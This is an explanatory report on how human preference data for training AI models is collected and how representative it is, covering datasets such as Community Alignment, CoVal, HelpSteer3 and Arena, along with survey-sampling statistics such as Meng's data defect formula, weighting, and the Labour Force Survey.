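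Asking a model the same question several times does little to vary the values its answers express. Among four answers produced this way, on average, at least one expressed traditional values only 15% of the time, and at least one expressed survival values 30% of the time. Zhang and colleagues instead asked one model for four answers at once "that represent diverse values". They call this negatively correlated sampling, because including one kind of answer makes a similar one less likely. It raised the figure for traditional values to 60% and the figure for survival values to 53%.

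They then tested whether the variety affected training. Using prompts from PRISM, they prepared three sets of candidate answers: several independent answers from one model, the original answers from PRISM's 21 models, and varied answers from one model. An AI judge picked the answer in each group that best fitted a chosen value, and the researchers used four methods to steer two Llama models towards those choices. When they used DPO to train the larger Llama towards traditional values, the judge preferred the trained model to the original in 50% of cases with independent answers, 53% with PRISM's answers and 82% with varied answers. Varied answers gave the best result in 31 of the 32 combinations of value, method and model.

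This is strong evidence that ordinary candidates leave out information needed for training. It is weaker evidence about real people, because the same AI judge supplied the labels and scored the results. Human annotators disagree with one another, and a model trained on their votes might still not please them.

The method also has drawbacks for a public source. Deliberately varied answers differ from the on-policy data that developers want. The source could include one natural answer in each set, as Meta did for the first turn of each conversation. Someone must also decide which differences to show. The instruction to represent "diverse values" didn't specify them, so they depended on Llama. A funder could keep an option from the public by changing the instruction.

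### Meta's much larger but less representative pool

Meta's preference dataset, Community Alignment, contains 233,319 comparisons from 3,603 annotators in five countries, whom Meta hired through a data-labelling company for 28 to 90 dollars an hour. These annotators were a separate group from the 15,000 people in the YouGov survey, which covered the same countries. The median annotator completed 26 conversations, and two-thirds of the comparisons are in languages other than English.

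Meta tried to match this pool to each country's users of generative AI, rather than to the whole public, on age, gender and education, but this proved difficult. People over 55 had so much trouble with the software that staff had to help them by video call. In India, 69% of the annotators were men. France, Italy and India lack good official figures on ethnicity, so Meta used substitutes such as immigration status. All annotators had to know some English, because the instructions were in English and the auditors needed to read the annotators' explanations. This requirement probably kept out many people with less education.

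After a first round in spring 2025, Meta ran a second that autumn to recruit more people from the missing groups. It then selected subsets balanced on age, gender and ethnicity, totalling 2,215 people, but gave up on balancing education. In the balanced US subset, 41% had at least some graduate education and only 9% had no more than a secondary education. Zhang and colleagues warn against treating the subsets as fully representative. The 233,319 comparisons come from the whole pool, including people outside these subsets.

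Meta's quality checks were unusually thorough. New annotators completed ten practice tasks, and about 9% of these were attention tests in which only one of the four answers was related to the prompt. Meta excluded anyone who failed two. Auditors also read annotators' reasons for their choices, looking for copied text and signs of AI use, and Meta removed more than 350 annotators for repeated failures. These checks suit preference data because they don't penalize unusual opinions. However, nobody knows how many careless or dishonest annotators got through, since someone can pass an obvious attention test and still choose carelessly between two plausible answers.

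At least ten people judged each of 2,582 prompts, so researchers can see how opinion splits on the same question. Meta used Llama to help draft these shared prompts and told it to avoid politics, health, misinformation, human rights and several other subjects. Annotators could raise these subjects in their own prompts, but nobody else judged those conversations. The dataset therefore has many judgments per question on subjects like travel, writing and career advice, but very little evidence of how people would split on political subjects, such as a chatbot's refusal to name the winner of the 2020 election.

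### Asking people for their reasons

According to *Collective alignment* (2025), OpenAI recruited about 1,000 people in 19 countries, around a third of them in the US, to compare their views with its Model Spec, a public document on how its models should behave. Participants had to be able to read English. OpenAI chose prompts on disputed subjects, and participants ranked four answers to each and explained their choices. OpenAI had generated three of the four answers to represent different opinions.

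OpenAI then had its GPT-5 Thinking model rank the same answers according to the Model Spec, and people agreed with that ranking about 80% of the time. Most of the disagreements concerned political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories. The 80% is hard to interpret because OpenAI had already trained the model on human preference data, so some of the agreement may come from that training rather than from the Model Spec.

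OpenAI turned the disagreements into proposed changes, then adopted some, postponed others and rejected the rest. It also weighed concerns that participants had not considered, such as the risk of mass political manipulation. Few developers have shown as openly what they did with the public's answers. But OpenAI chose the prompts, interpreted the results and made the final decisions, and it did not ask participants whether the proposals matched what they meant. In Coyne's terms, the participants gave evidence about preferences but had no authority.

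The same study, *CoVal* (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, 2026), also asked people to judge possible reasons for preferring an answer. After ranking the answers to a prompt, each participant rated six criteria, such as giving arguments on both sides, from −10 (avoid this) to 10 (do this). Participants could also write their own criteria. People's criteria sometimes conflicted. For a question about the economic advantages of polygyny in rural Senegal, one criterion was to leave out religious commentary unless the user asked for it, and another was to explain the Islamic context.

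OpenAI used language models to remove vague, contradictory or irrelevant criteria. It published the remaining criteria, about 15,000 for 986 prompts, as CoVal-full. For each prompt, a shorter version called CoVal-core keeps up to four popular criteria that don't conflict with each other. It is easier to use but mostly reflects the dominant view.

Criteria can be turned into a score for any new answer. In CoVal-full the score is

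$$\text{score} = \frac{\sum_{i} \bar{r}_i \, n_i^{1/4}}{\text{highest achievable total}}$$

where the sum covers the criteria that the answer meets, *r̄* is a criterion's average rating and *n* is the number of people who rated it. The fourth root gives widely rated criteria more weight, but only a little. A criterion that 16 people rate 4 on average adds 4 × 2 = 8 to the total. A criterion that one person writes and rates 9 adds 9, because nobody else saw it. A public source that used this formula would let one determined participant outweigh 16 others, so it should have other people rate the written criteria as well.

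Hitzig and colleagues tested the scores on 140 of the prompts with 982 people, of whom 685 had taken part before and 297 were new. Each person ranked three answers to a prompt: the original crowd favourite, a version that a model had rewritten to fit the criteria, and a version rewritten to be generally more helpful and clear. When two answers had different scores, people preferred the higher-scoring one just over 60% of the time. The scores matched the crowd's combined ranking on 75% of pairs with CoVal-full and 76% with CoVal-core.

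Both results can be true because combining votes hides disagreement. If 60 of 100 people prefer one answer, a score that picks it matches the majority vote but only 60 people's individual preferences. The scores predicted the choices of new participants about as well as the choices of people who had helped write the criteria, which suggests that the scores didn't just capture preferences peculiar to one group.

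The test was still fairly easy. Two of the three pairs included an answer that a model had written to meet the criteria, so a preference for that answer would be enough to make the scores look accurate. On the original answers, before any rewriting, the scores matched the crowd's preference on only 61% of pairs for CoVal-full and 58% for CoVal-core, even though the same people had supplied the criteria. Hitzig and colleagues caution that the two sets of answers are not directly comparable. These results suggest that rated criteria carry information about why people prefer an answer, but not enough to replace their votes.

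### What happens to disagreement in HelpSteer3

NVIDIA's HelpSteer3 is a good dataset for training AI but a poor one for learning what the public thinks. *HelpSteer3-Preference* reports that NVIDIA hired more than 6,400 annotators from 77 countries and regions through Scale AI and the translation company Translated. Scientific questions went to people with relevant degrees, and programming questions went to people with software engineering experience. Three to five annotators judged each pair of responses on a scale from "slightly better" to "much better" and gave a short reason. They could search the internet but not use a chatbot.

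For each pair, NVIDIA then kept the three votes that agreed most, and dropped the pair if even those differed widely. Suppose five people judge the two answers about the 2020 election. Three think naming the winner is better, and two think declining to answer is much better. NVIDIA's method would keep the three and record a unanimous preference. If only three people had judged the pair and split two to one just as strongly, NVIDIA would have dropped it as too subjective.

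Removing votes that differ from the rest makes sense when a question has a right answer, as in programming. Reward models trained on the 40,476 remaining samples beat earlier ones by about ten percentage points on two standard tests. But a public source that removed these votes would delete the disagreements that people most want it to record. It would also look more reliable than it was, since filtering raises the measured agreement between annotators. NVIDIA reports agreement of 0.89, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, and attributes this partly to the filtering.

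The vendors may also have affected the annotators' judgments. Scale AI's annotators tended to say that one response was clearly better, while Translated's were more cautious. NVIDIA suspects that differences in annotator training explain this, though Translated's annotators also had different and possibly easier prompts. A public source that hired a different vendor in each country could mistake differences between vendors for differences between countries. To check, it could have two vendors recruit people in the same country to judge the same pairs of responses.

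### Arena and unequal access

Arena began in 2023 as a research project at the University of California, Berkeley. Anyone can visit its website, type a prompt and vote between answers from two unnamed models, and Arena combines the votes into a ranking using the Bradley-Terry model. Because visitors keep arriving with new questions, its data stay current, unlike those of one-off datasets. But Arena doesn't choose its voters, and people can use the open voting to raise a favoured model's ranking.

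*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan et al., 2025) examined about 2 million votes on 243 models and found that Arena had let a few developers test many versions of a model privately and publish only the best score. Meta tested 27 versions before it released Llama 4. If 27 versions were equally good and each score contained some random error, the highest score would be about two standard errors too high by chance alone.

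Developers also received very different amounts of Arena data. Singh and colleagues estimate that OpenAI got 20.4% of it and Google 19.2%, while 83 open models shared 29.7%. Arena showed some companies' models to visitors far more often than others, and it quietly retired 205 models, although its official list named only 47. When Singh and colleagues raised the share of Arena data in a model's training from zero to 70%, its win rate on a test made from Arena questions rose from 23.5% to 49.9%. Part of that gain may have come from the model learning Arena's style of question rather than becoming better in general.

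Many of the researchers work for Cohere, whose own models seemed to be getting too few votes, and they disclose this. Their estimates of data access also assume that a developer's share of the data equals its share of the votes, but the basic facts about private testing don't depend on that assumption. Singh and colleagues asked Arena to publish every score permanently, set a public limit on private tests, retire open and closed models at equal rates, choose which models to show based on how uncertain their rankings are, and list every model it removes. A public source could adopt all these rules before it opened, when no developer would have privileges to defend.

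Arena has since become a large company. In October 2026, investors led by Lightspeed and Khosla Ventures put in 200 million dollars and valued it at 3.1 billion, according to *AI Evaluation Platform Arena Raised a $200 Million Series B* (HedgeCo.Net, 2026). *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company's revenue comes from a paid evaluation service. The service launched in September 2025 and sells AI labs and other companies detailed analysis based on visitors' feedback, according to *AI评测平台Arena完成2亿美元B轮融资* ("AI evaluation platform Arena completes 200-million-dollar Series B funding") (杨, 2026).

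Arena calls itself a neutral third party, but it now sells services to companies it ranks. That gives it a motive to please its largest customers, even if it never acts on that motive. The figures on unequal access end in spring 2025, before the paid service began, so they don't show how fairly Arena treats developers today.

### What has been tested and what nobody has tried

| Dataset | Who paid | Who judged | Size | Main checks | What was published |
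|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's helpful and harmless data | Anthropic | 115 people, most work by 28 | 169,352 comparisons | Limited, in NVIDIA's view | Choices without annotator identities |
| OpenAssistant | Contributors unpaid | Over 13,500 volunteers | 461,292 quality ratings | Points, spam flags, moderators | Conversations, ratings and combined rankings |
| PRISM | Meta grant, plus other companies and public and charitable funders | 1,500 people from Prolific | 68,371 rated responses | Request not to use AI, privacy screening | Ratings linked to pseudonymous profiles |
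| Community Alignment | Meta | 3,603 people hired through a vendor | 233,319 comparisons | Practice tasks, attention tests, audits of reasons | Individual choices, 44% with explanations |
| Collective Alignment 1 and CoVal | OpenAI | About 1,000 people in 19 countries | 986 prompts, about 15,000 criteria | AI filtering, follow-up study with 982 people | Public input, criteria and ratings |
| HelpSteer3 | NVIDIA | Over 6,400 people from two vendors | 40,476 samples | Three to five votes per pair, outliers removed | Filtered judgments under an open licence |
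| Arena | Investors and paying customers | Any visitor | About 2 million votes studied in 2025 | Model names hidden from voters | About 100,000 votes with prompts, 1.9 million without |

Deliberate variety in the candidate answers is the best-supported design feature. It is the only one that a team tested by training models with and without it. Evidence from PRISM supports using large, mixed groups of people rather than small or narrow ones, at least for choosing among existing models. Rated criteria have passed a limited test. Projects have also shown that it is practical to link votes to pseudonymous profiles, ask many people the same question, and balance a pool of participants by age, gender and ethnicity. Nobody has measured how much any of these three steps improves a trained model.

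No project in the table selected annotators at random from the whole population. Meta's YouGov survey came closest, but it covered only 60 prompts, and Meta turned to a vendor when it needed hundreds of thousands of comparisons. A public source could also use a carefully chosen sample of people for disputed questions and a cheaper pool of annotators when it needs many comparisons. It could give both groups some of the same prompts to see how much their judgments differ.

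No developer has promised in advance to follow a vote. OpenAI came closest by reporting what it did with its participants' answers, but it decided afterwards which ones to accept. No project has regularly shown the same prompts, with answers from new models, to new samples of people chosen in the same way. Doing so would show how quickly preference data go out of date. Meta ran a second round, but it was meant to correct the demographics of its sample. Outside scrutiny has mostly come from people the projects didn't invite. Singh and colleagues, for example, had to collect some of Arena's votes by scraping its website.

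Researchers could already run one version of the missing experiment on annotators without collecting new votes. Meta has published individual votes and marked balanced subsets, so researchers could train one reward model on a balanced subset and another on an equally large random part of the full pool, then compare how the two models rank the same new answers. A clear difference would show that even modest changes in the mix of annotators matter. If there were no clear difference, the question would remain open, because both groups contain so few people without higher education.

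## Survey statistics on who answers and who does not

A public source could publish every vote its annotators cast and still give a wrong figure for the population. Survey statisticians have studied this problem for most of a century. They list the population, select people from the list, persuade them to answer, and correct for those who don't. Most preference datasets skip the first two steps because they start with people who have already signed up for paid work or come across a website.

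### Choosing people from a list

A sampling frame is the list from which a survey draws its sample. The US has no public register of all its adults, so surveys there often start with addresses. In *Unrepresentative Big Surveys Significantly Overestimate US Vaccine Uptake* (2021), Bradley, Kuriwaki and colleagues describe how the polling company Ipsos recruits its KnowledgePanel, a standing group of people who answer surveys online. Ipsos draws addresses at random from the US Postal Service's delivery file and invites the people who live there. It gives a tablet and internet access to those who have no connection at home.

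This makes the panel a probability sample, in which everyone on the list has a known, non-zero chance of selection. The chances don't have to be equal. If a survey picks one adult from each address, someone who lives alone is twice as likely to be picked as someone in a couple, and the statistician can correct for this by counting the person in the couple twice. But a person's opinions must not affect their chance of selection. Any remaining difference between the sample and the population is then due to luck, and statisticians can calculate how large it is likely to be.

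An annotation platform's sampling frame is its membership list. A public source could draw names at random from the members of Prolific, but people who had never joined would have no chance of being selected. Official surveys can have a milder form of the same problem. For its Household Pulse survey, the US Census Bureau selected households at random from a national address file, but only those for which it had an email address or mobile number, about 81% of the total. The Bureau could learn nothing from the survey about the other 19%, however many people answered.

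### Weighting and its limits

Suppose 1,000 annotators, 700 young and 300 older, choose between two answers, A and B. If 60% of the young annotators and 40% of the older ones prefer A, then A gets 420 young votes and 120 older votes, or 54% of the total.

Now suppose that only 40% of the population is young. Weighting corrects for this by counting each young annotator as 0.4/0.7, or about 0.57 of a person, and each older one as 0.6/0.3, or two people. The result is

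$$0.4 \times 60\% + 0.6 \times 40\% = 48\%$$

so the majority now prefers B. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, a score gap of 0.16 in A's favour becomes a gap of 0.08 in B's, although nobody has changed their vote.

Weighting makes the estimate less precise, because it now depends heavily on 300 older people. The statistician Leslie Kish gave a standard formula for the loss:

$$n_w = \frac{n}{1 + CV^2}$$

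where *n* is the number of respondents and *CV* is the standard deviation of the weights divided by their mean. In this example the 1,000 annotators are worth 700 equally weighted ones.

A more serious problem is that weighting assumes the people who answered resemble the people in the same group who didn't. Older people who work on annotation platforms are probably more comfortable with chatbots than most people their age. If only 30% of all older people prefer A, rather than the 40% in the pool, the true figure for the population is 42%, and the weighted estimate of 48% is six points too high. Weighting can also make the estimate worse. If 55% of all older people prefer A, the true figure is 57%, and the unweighted estimate of 54% is closer than the weighted one.

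A source could weight its data by more characteristics, such as education or how often people use chatbots. But it needs to know the population total for each one, and those totals often don't exist for the characteristics that matter most. Governments publish how many people are over 65, for example, but not how many distrust AI.

### The formula for a biased sample

In 2018 the statistician Xiao-Li Meng published an exact formula for the error of a sample average:

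$$\bar{Y}_n - \bar{Y}_N = \rho \times \sqrt{\frac{N - n}{n}} \times \sigma$$

The left side is the sample average minus the population average. *N* is the size of the population and *n* is the number of people who answered. The standard deviation σ measures how much opinions vary and is 0.5 when people split evenly between two options. Meng calls ρ the data defect correlation, which is the correlation, across the whole population, between answering and holding the opinion.

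The formula follows from the definition of an average. Respondents' average opinion differs from the population's by the covariance between answering and opinion, divided by the share of people who answer. Writing the covariance as the correlation ρ times the two standard deviations gives Meng's version.

Imagine that a million Americans volunteer as annotators, out of about 250 million adults. The population is evenly split between A and B, and ρ is 0.005, which most researchers would ignore as practically zero. The error is then

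$$0.005 \times \sqrt{249} \times 0.5 \approx 0.039$$

or about four percentage points. The usual margin of error for a million people is a tenth of a point, so the source would report a wrong figure with great confidence. Very little has to go wrong for this to happen. A correlation of 0.005 means that about 4.3 in every thousand supporters of A volunteered, compared with 3.7 in every thousand supporters of B.

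Meng also worked out how large a perfect random sample would need to be to do equally well:

$$n_{\text{eff}} \approx \frac{n}{N - n} \times \frac{1}{\rho^2} = \frac{1}{249} \times 40{,}000 \approx 160$$

The million volunteers give an estimate about as accurate as one from 160 randomly chosen people. Recruiting another million in the same way would leave the error at four points, because supporters of A would still make up 54% of the pool.

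Random selection works because it keeps ρ tiny. In a population of 250 million, ρ is typically about 0.00006, roughly an eightieth of the value in the example. *Nonprobability Samples for Small Area Estimation* (2026), a review of methods for samples without random selection, points out that Kish's formula leaves out this kind of bias. A dataset could therefore have an effective sample size in the thousands by Kish's formula but only in the hundreds by Meng's.

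Meng's formula is hard to apply because nobody can calculate ρ without knowing the true population average. Researchers have calculated it mainly for vaccinations and elections, where officials eventually count everyone, but there will never be a full count of which chatbot answers the public prefers.

### Three vaccine surveys

In early 2021, three online surveys asked American adults whether they had received a COVID-19 vaccine. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) also collected counts of the doses, so Bradley and colleagues could check the surveys against an official figure.

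| Survey | Typical number of respondents | Who received invitations | Error by mid-May 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delphi-Facebook | 250,000 a week | A random sample of active Facebook users | 17 points |
| Household Pulse | 75,000 per round | A random sample of households with an email address or mobile number on file | 14 points |
| Axios-Ipsos | 1,000 per round | Members of Ipsos's KnowledgePanel | 4.2 points |

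In April, the Facebook survey's quarter of a million weekly responses gave a less accurate estimate than ten random responses would have. The Axios-Ipsos survey's margins of error were much wider, and they included the CDC's figure in 10 of 11 rounds.

All three surveys used random selection at some point, so the large errors must have come from who was on the list and who chose to answer. An institution running a public source of feedback could likewise truthfully advertise that it invites annotators at random and still produce badly wrong results.

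Weighting did not remove the error in the larger surveys. People with no more than a high-school education are 39% of American adults but made up only 14% of respondents in one March round of Household Pulse. They were much less likely to have had the vaccine than people with postgraduate degrees. The Census Bureau weighted their answers up to 39%, yet the survey still overestimated vaccination by more than ten percentage points in late May. The less educated people who answered the survey had probably accepted the vaccine more readily than those who did not answer.

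Bradley and colleagues also weighted the Axios-Ipsos responses by only age and gender, as the Facebook survey did. The resulting estimate was two points too high, while the Facebook survey's was 11 points too high at the time, so most of the difference came from how Ipsos recruited people. The researchers suspect that politics and rural residence explain some of the error in the two larger surveys, neither of which weighted on them.

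The comparison is imperfect because Axios-Ipsos asked whether people knew anyone who had received the vaccine, with "Yes, I have" as one possible answer, while the other surveys asked directly. The CDC's count may also have been wrong, although errors of 5 or 10% would not explain the gaps. Small surveys can be inaccurate too. Two of three other small or medium-sized surveys that Bradley and colleagues examined also missed the CDC's figure.

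*Big data, big problems* (2021), a reply defending the Facebook survey, accepts that the survey overestimated vaccination but argues that its purpose was to detect trends quickly in small areas. It estimates that, for deciding where to send resources, the survey's effective sample size was thousands or tens of thousands of responses a week. A similar defence could apply to a public source of feedback data. Even if its annotators were not typical, their ratings might correctly show that people preferred a new model to the old one.

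That works only if the bias stays the same, and in the vaccine surveys it grew. Both large surveys overstated the level of vaccination and how fast it was rising. In March they ranked the states very differently from the CDC, though by May their rankings were fairly close. Bradley and colleagues explain that the bias can grow even if the same kinds of people keep answering. While vaccines were scarce, vaccination depended on who was eligible. Later it depended on personal choice, which may have been more closely related to willingness to answer surveys. Similarly, a pool of annotators might fairly represent opinions about chatbots on a subject this year and misrepresent them next year, once the subject had become a party-political issue.

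### An opt-in panel in the 2024 election

Anyone can join an opt-in panel, so nobody knows its members' chances of selection. The polling company YouGov, which Meta used to compare people's values with those of chatbots, makes up for this by matching. It starts with a random list of adults from census data and, for each one, finds the YouGov member most similar in characteristics such as gender and race, so that the finished sample looks like the population.

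Chooi (2026), in *The Persistent Non-Response Bias in a Sample-Matched Poll*, checked how well sample matching worked for 60,000 Americans whom the Cooperative Election Study recruited from YouGov in 2024. The matched sample underestimated Donald Trump's share of the vote in every state, typically by 13 points. Among people whose votes could be confirmed, the typical error was still 12 points. The Texas sample had 4,222 people and the Wyoming sample had 88, but by Meng's measure they were only as accurate as random samples of 19 and 17 people.

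These effective sizes are slightly too low, because they come from comparing all the adults in the sample, including some who didn't vote, with the people who did. The study's published weights remove most of the error, but they use the election result, so they couldn't have been calculated before the election.

The same sample did much better on Kamala Harris, with a typical error of five points before any adjustment for turnout. Matching the sample on gender and race was enough for one candidate but not the other, which is a reason not to certify a panel as "representative" once and for all.

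Chooi then tried to correct the Trump figures by assuming that the correlation would be the same as in 2016. This cut the typical error from 13 points to five. A public source could do something similar by asking its annotators a few questions for which official figures exist, such as whether they voted or have a job. If the sample's answers differed from those figures, the source would be warned of a skew and could perhaps make a rough correction. A match would be weaker evidence that the sample was representative, since a sample can have the right share of voters and still differ from the public in its opinions about chatbots.

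The two panels answered different questions in different years, so KnowledgePanel's better record in 2021 does not show how much of the difference comes from random recruitment. A fair test would put the same questions to both kinds of panel in the same week and compare the answers with official records. A public source could also have both panels vote on a set of chatbot answers. If their votes were similar even where they differed on the questions checked against official records, the cheaper panel might be good enough. Opt-in panels also attract fake respondents, which is a separate problem from who chooses to join.

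### Many ratings from one person

Statistical formulas usually treat each answer as separate evidence, but 70 ratings from one person are not as informative as one rating from each of 70 people. Someone who likes short answers will tend to prefer them every time. The intraclass correlation measures this as the share of all the variation in ratings that comes from lasting differences between people. If each person gives *m* ratings, the design effect is

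$$1 + (m - 1) \times \text{intraclass correlation}$$

and dividing the number of ratings by it gives the effective number. With 70 ratings each and an intraclass correlation of 0.05, the design effect is 1 + 69 × 0.05, or 4.45. A thousand annotators would then supply 70,000 ratings with the information of about 15,700 independent ones.

At an illustrative correlation of 0.05 between ratings by the same person, one person's ratings can never be worth more than 20 independent ratings, however many they give. The 169,352 comparisons in Anthropic's early dataset came from 115 people, so they would be worth at most 2,300 independent ratings. The true figure would be lower, because 28 of those people made most of the comparisons. Meta's Community Alignment has about 65 comparisons per person, so at the same correlation its 233,319 comparisons would be worth about 56,000. The correlation is likely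 to be higher for matters of taste, where people differ in lasting ways, than for questions of fact.

This problem doesn't arise when a source reports votes on a single prompt, because each person has voted only once. It does affect claims about prompts in general, including anything a reward model learns about what people tend to like. The calculation also covers only random error. Collecting fewer ratings from someone whose tastes nobody else shares does not make that person more representative.

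### The UK Labour Force Survey

The Labour Force Survey, the main source of Britain's employment figures, shows what can happen to a well-funded probability sample when people stop answering. The Office for National Statistics (ONS) selects households at random and interviews each one five times, at three-month intervals. According to City AM's *New labour force survey could be delayed to 2027 amid falling participation*, the response rate fell from 39% in 2019 to 13% in 2023. ONS stopped publishing figures from the survey in October 2023 and resumed in February 2024, but the figures no longer had official accreditation.

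To repair the survey, ONS offered people more money to take part, hired more interviewers, brought back face-to-face interviews and, from January 2024, selected more households. By early 2026 the number of responses had risen from about 44,000 to 80,078, close to its level before the pandemic (ONS, 2026). The response rate recovered much less. In the first quarter of 2026, only 25.1% of eligible households in Great Britain gave an interview, and almost 45% refused outright. The number of responses rose partly because ONS asked more households, which makes the estimates more precise but doesn't make the people who answer more typical of the population.

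Still more people dropped out over repeated interviews. The response rate was 33.4% for households on their first interview and 20.7% for those on their fifth. According to ONS, people in their twenties, unemployed people, large households and residents of inner London were especially likely to drop out. Similar losses are likely in a public source that keeps the same annotators for a year.

A public source of feedback data would also have to do without two methods that the Labour Force Survey relies on. When someone is out, another adult in the household can answer for them, which happened for 36.6% of people aged 16 and over. This wouldn't work for feedback data, because someone who can report whether their partner has a job still can't reliably say which of two chatbot answers their partner would prefer. When a household misses an interview, ONS can carry forward its previous answers,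 which account for about 11,000 of the 80,078 responses. Feedback can't be carried forward in this way when the model changes, because last quarter's vote was on the old model's answer.

ONS studied how much the people who did not answer mattered by linking survey answers to tax data on employees and recalculating the survey weights (McKeown and Ayoubkhani, 2026, *Building a clearer picture of the labour market*). The new weights raised the estimated employment rate by 0.8 percentage points for the beginning of 2024. They made no substantial difference throughout 2025, after responses had recovered.

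An error of 0.8 points is large for an employment rate, since economists watch changes of a tenth of a point. But it is small compared with the errors in the vaccine surveys, even though most households hadn't answered. A low response rate makes bias possible but doesn't show how large it is. The size depends on how strongly people's answers are related to their willingness to respond, which a public source wouldn't know for opinions on chatbots. McKeown and Ayoubkhani call the research a proof of concept and caution that it doesn't establish the true level of employment.

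The bias also changed direction. ONS found that the survey's sample had too few employees in 2019, too many from mid-2020 until the end of 2021, and then too few again. A correction like Chooi's, which assumes that the old bias will continue, would have made the figures worse during the pandemic. The survey's weights already covered age, sex, location and housing tenure, but these could not fully correct for differences in employment.

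Improving a survey can temporarily distort the trends it measures. EconoTimes' *UK Survey Improvements Likely Raised Employment Growth Estimates Temporarily* (2026) reports that the Labour Force Survey figures of October 2026 showed a rise of 314,000 employees in a year, while payroll records indicated a fall of 92,000. ONS thinks better data collection probably raised the survey's growth figures temporarily. If a public source of feedback recruited better annotators halfway through a year, it could easily mistake the effect of their arrival for a change in people's opinions of the latest models.

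ONS is trying to avoid such a break by running a new online-first survey alongside the old one, which is expensive. In May 2026 a systems error moved too many telephone interviewers to the new survey, and responses to the old one fell for more than five weeks. ONS simulated the drop in responses 10,000 times for each of three earlier periods and found that it rarely changed the main employment rates by more than 0.1 percentage points. The switch will most likely happen in November 2027, according to Allwork.Space's *U.K. Delays Labor Market Survey Overhaul To 2027* (2026). ONS is also studying whether to make its social surveys compulsory, a power that a public source of preference data is unlikely to have.

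The survey's basic design would still suit a public source. Each quarter, a fifth of the households are new and the rest have taken part before. With a similar panel, a source could compare the same people's reactions to successive models, use the new arrivals to check whether experienced annotators had become unusual, and replace people before they tired of the work.

### What a good annotator costs

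Kirk and colleagues paid PRISM's participants £9 an hour for a task that took 70 minutes on average, or about £10.50 each. Each participant rated about 46 responses, so each rating cost roughly 23 pence, excluding platform fees and staff costs.

Random recruitment costs more because the institution has to find and persuade people. ONS had 832 face-to-face interviewers in July 2026 and needed at least 875. Allwork.Space reports that the voucher for participants in Britain's labour surveys recently doubled to £20. ONS (2026) said in July that it was working out what its most important statistics cost to produce. A public source could save money by inviting people by post and collecting votes online, as Ipsos does, but it would still need staff to help people who struggled with the software.

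The two methods should be compared by the cost of reaching a given accuracy, not by price per person. At PRISM's rate, a million volunteers would cost £10.5 million. If their pool had the four-point bias from the earlier example, it would be only as accurate as 160 random respondents, who would cost £160,000 even at £1,000 each. Real random samples are less accurate than that ideal because many people refuse to take part. In mid-May 2021, the Axios-Ipsos poll of about 1,000 people was off by 4.2 points, which is about the typical error of a perfect random sample of 140. That was still far more accurate than the Facebook survey, which had 250 times as many people.

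The costs also affect how many ratings to collect from each person. A standard result for this kind of sample puts the most economical number at

$$m = \sqrt{\frac{\text{cost of recruiting a person}}{\text{cost of one rating}} \times \frac{1 - \text{intraclass correlation}}{\text{intraclass correlation}}}$$

Suppose a rating costs 25 pence and the intraclass correlation is 0.05. If recruiting a person costs £2, as it might on an opt-in platform, the source should collect about 12 ratings from each person. If recruiting a person costs £100, it should collect about 87 from each. A probability panel therefore has good reason to keep its members for several sessions, as long as they don't get tired or drop out.

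Random recruitment would probably still cost too much for bulk training data. But if a random sample and a cheaper pool judged several hundred of the same prompts, and the pool favoured one kind of answer by six points more than the sample did, developers could allow for a similar bias in the pool's judgments of the remaining prompts. This assumes that the bias carries over to other prompts, and the election study gives reason for caution about that.

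### Sampling the prompts

A finding that most people prefer chatbots to take a position depends on the prompts used as well as the people asked. If someone at the institution picks the prompts by hand, adding more annotators does not make the finding representative of chatbot use in general.

Suppose the share of people who prefer the more direct answer varies from prompt to prompt with a standard deviation of 20 points. An average over 60 randomly chosen prompts would have a standard error of 2.6 points and a margin of error of about five, even if the entire population voted on every prompt. With 1,000 prompts, the margin would be a little over one point. A source with a fixed budget for ratings should therefore spread them over many prompts to get a general result, but concentrate them on a few to measure how opinion splits on a particular question.

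Real conversations are the most obvious sampling frame, but companies hold most of them. Dai describes the AI Observatory, which gathers as many publicly available chatbot transcripts as it can, and is cautiously optimistic about a new programme through which Anthropic releases data to researchers. Neither gives a public source a complete list to sample from. People who post their conversations online may have unusual ones, and a company that supplies conversations decides which to leave out.

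Annotators can also write their own prompts, as they did for PRISM. When Kirk and colleagues sorted PRISM's opening prompts by topic, 70% fell into 22 groups and the rest fit none of them. Inviting people to discuss their values or something controversial significantly changed the topics they chose. The prompts are therefore useful for studying disagreement but are not a sample of everyday use.

A public source could build a better frame by starting with its random sample of people. It could ask each person to consent to sharing one randomly chosen conversation from the past month, then remove or rewrite the personal details. The chance of selecting a given conversation would be the person's chance of selection divided by the number of conversations they had that month. Some people would refuse to share embarrassing or private conversations, so nonresponse would affect prompts too.

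The source would have to decide whether to represent people or conversations. Suppose that, out of 100 users, ten have 100 conversations a month each and the other 90 have ten each. The heavy users are a tenth of the people but account for 53% of the conversations. Sampling one conversation per person would show what the typical user wants. To describe the typical conversation instead, the source would have to give heavy users' prompts ten times the weight of other users' prompts. Neither method would collect prompts from people who don't use chatbots, so the source could ask them what they would want a chatbot to do when a relative or a public service uses one.

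Rare subjects need to be oversampled. If 2% of conversations are about politics, a random set of 500 prompts contains only about ten political ones. The source could choose 100 instead and count each as a tenth of a prompt when it reports overall results. But weighting cannot make up for a subject that the source has left out completely. Meta, for example, tried to exclude politics from its shared prompts.

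Random selection also protects against interference. If the source publishes its sampling frame and selection rule in advance, a funder can't quietly replace a prompt it dislikes.

### Beyond one country

The methods that worked best in the US and the UK depend on records and services that many countries lack. Ipsos needed a nearly complete list of addresses and a postal service that reaches them. ONS could measure its survey's bias because employers report their payroll to the tax authority. Weighting requires a recent census that covers the characteristics used in the weighting. Even Prolific could offer Kirk and colleagues census-matched samples only for the UK and the US.

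Response rates vary within countries, too. The Labour Force Survey's response rate in early 2026, counting answers carried forward, was 35.2% in the South West of England and 20.2% in the metropolitan West Midlands. A separate agency runs the survey in Northern Ireland. An institution working in 50 countries would need local partners in each.

Meng's formula can be used in any country, and *Exploring the big data paradox for various estimands using vaccination data* (2023) applies it to the international version of the Facebook survey. But each country needs its own official figure to check against, and a correlation measured in one country may not hold in another. The same correlation also causes a larger error in a larger population, for the same number of volunteers. With the correlation of 0.005 from the earlier example, a million volunteers from a population of 5 billion would be as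 informative as a random sample of about eight people, and their average would be wrong by 18 points.

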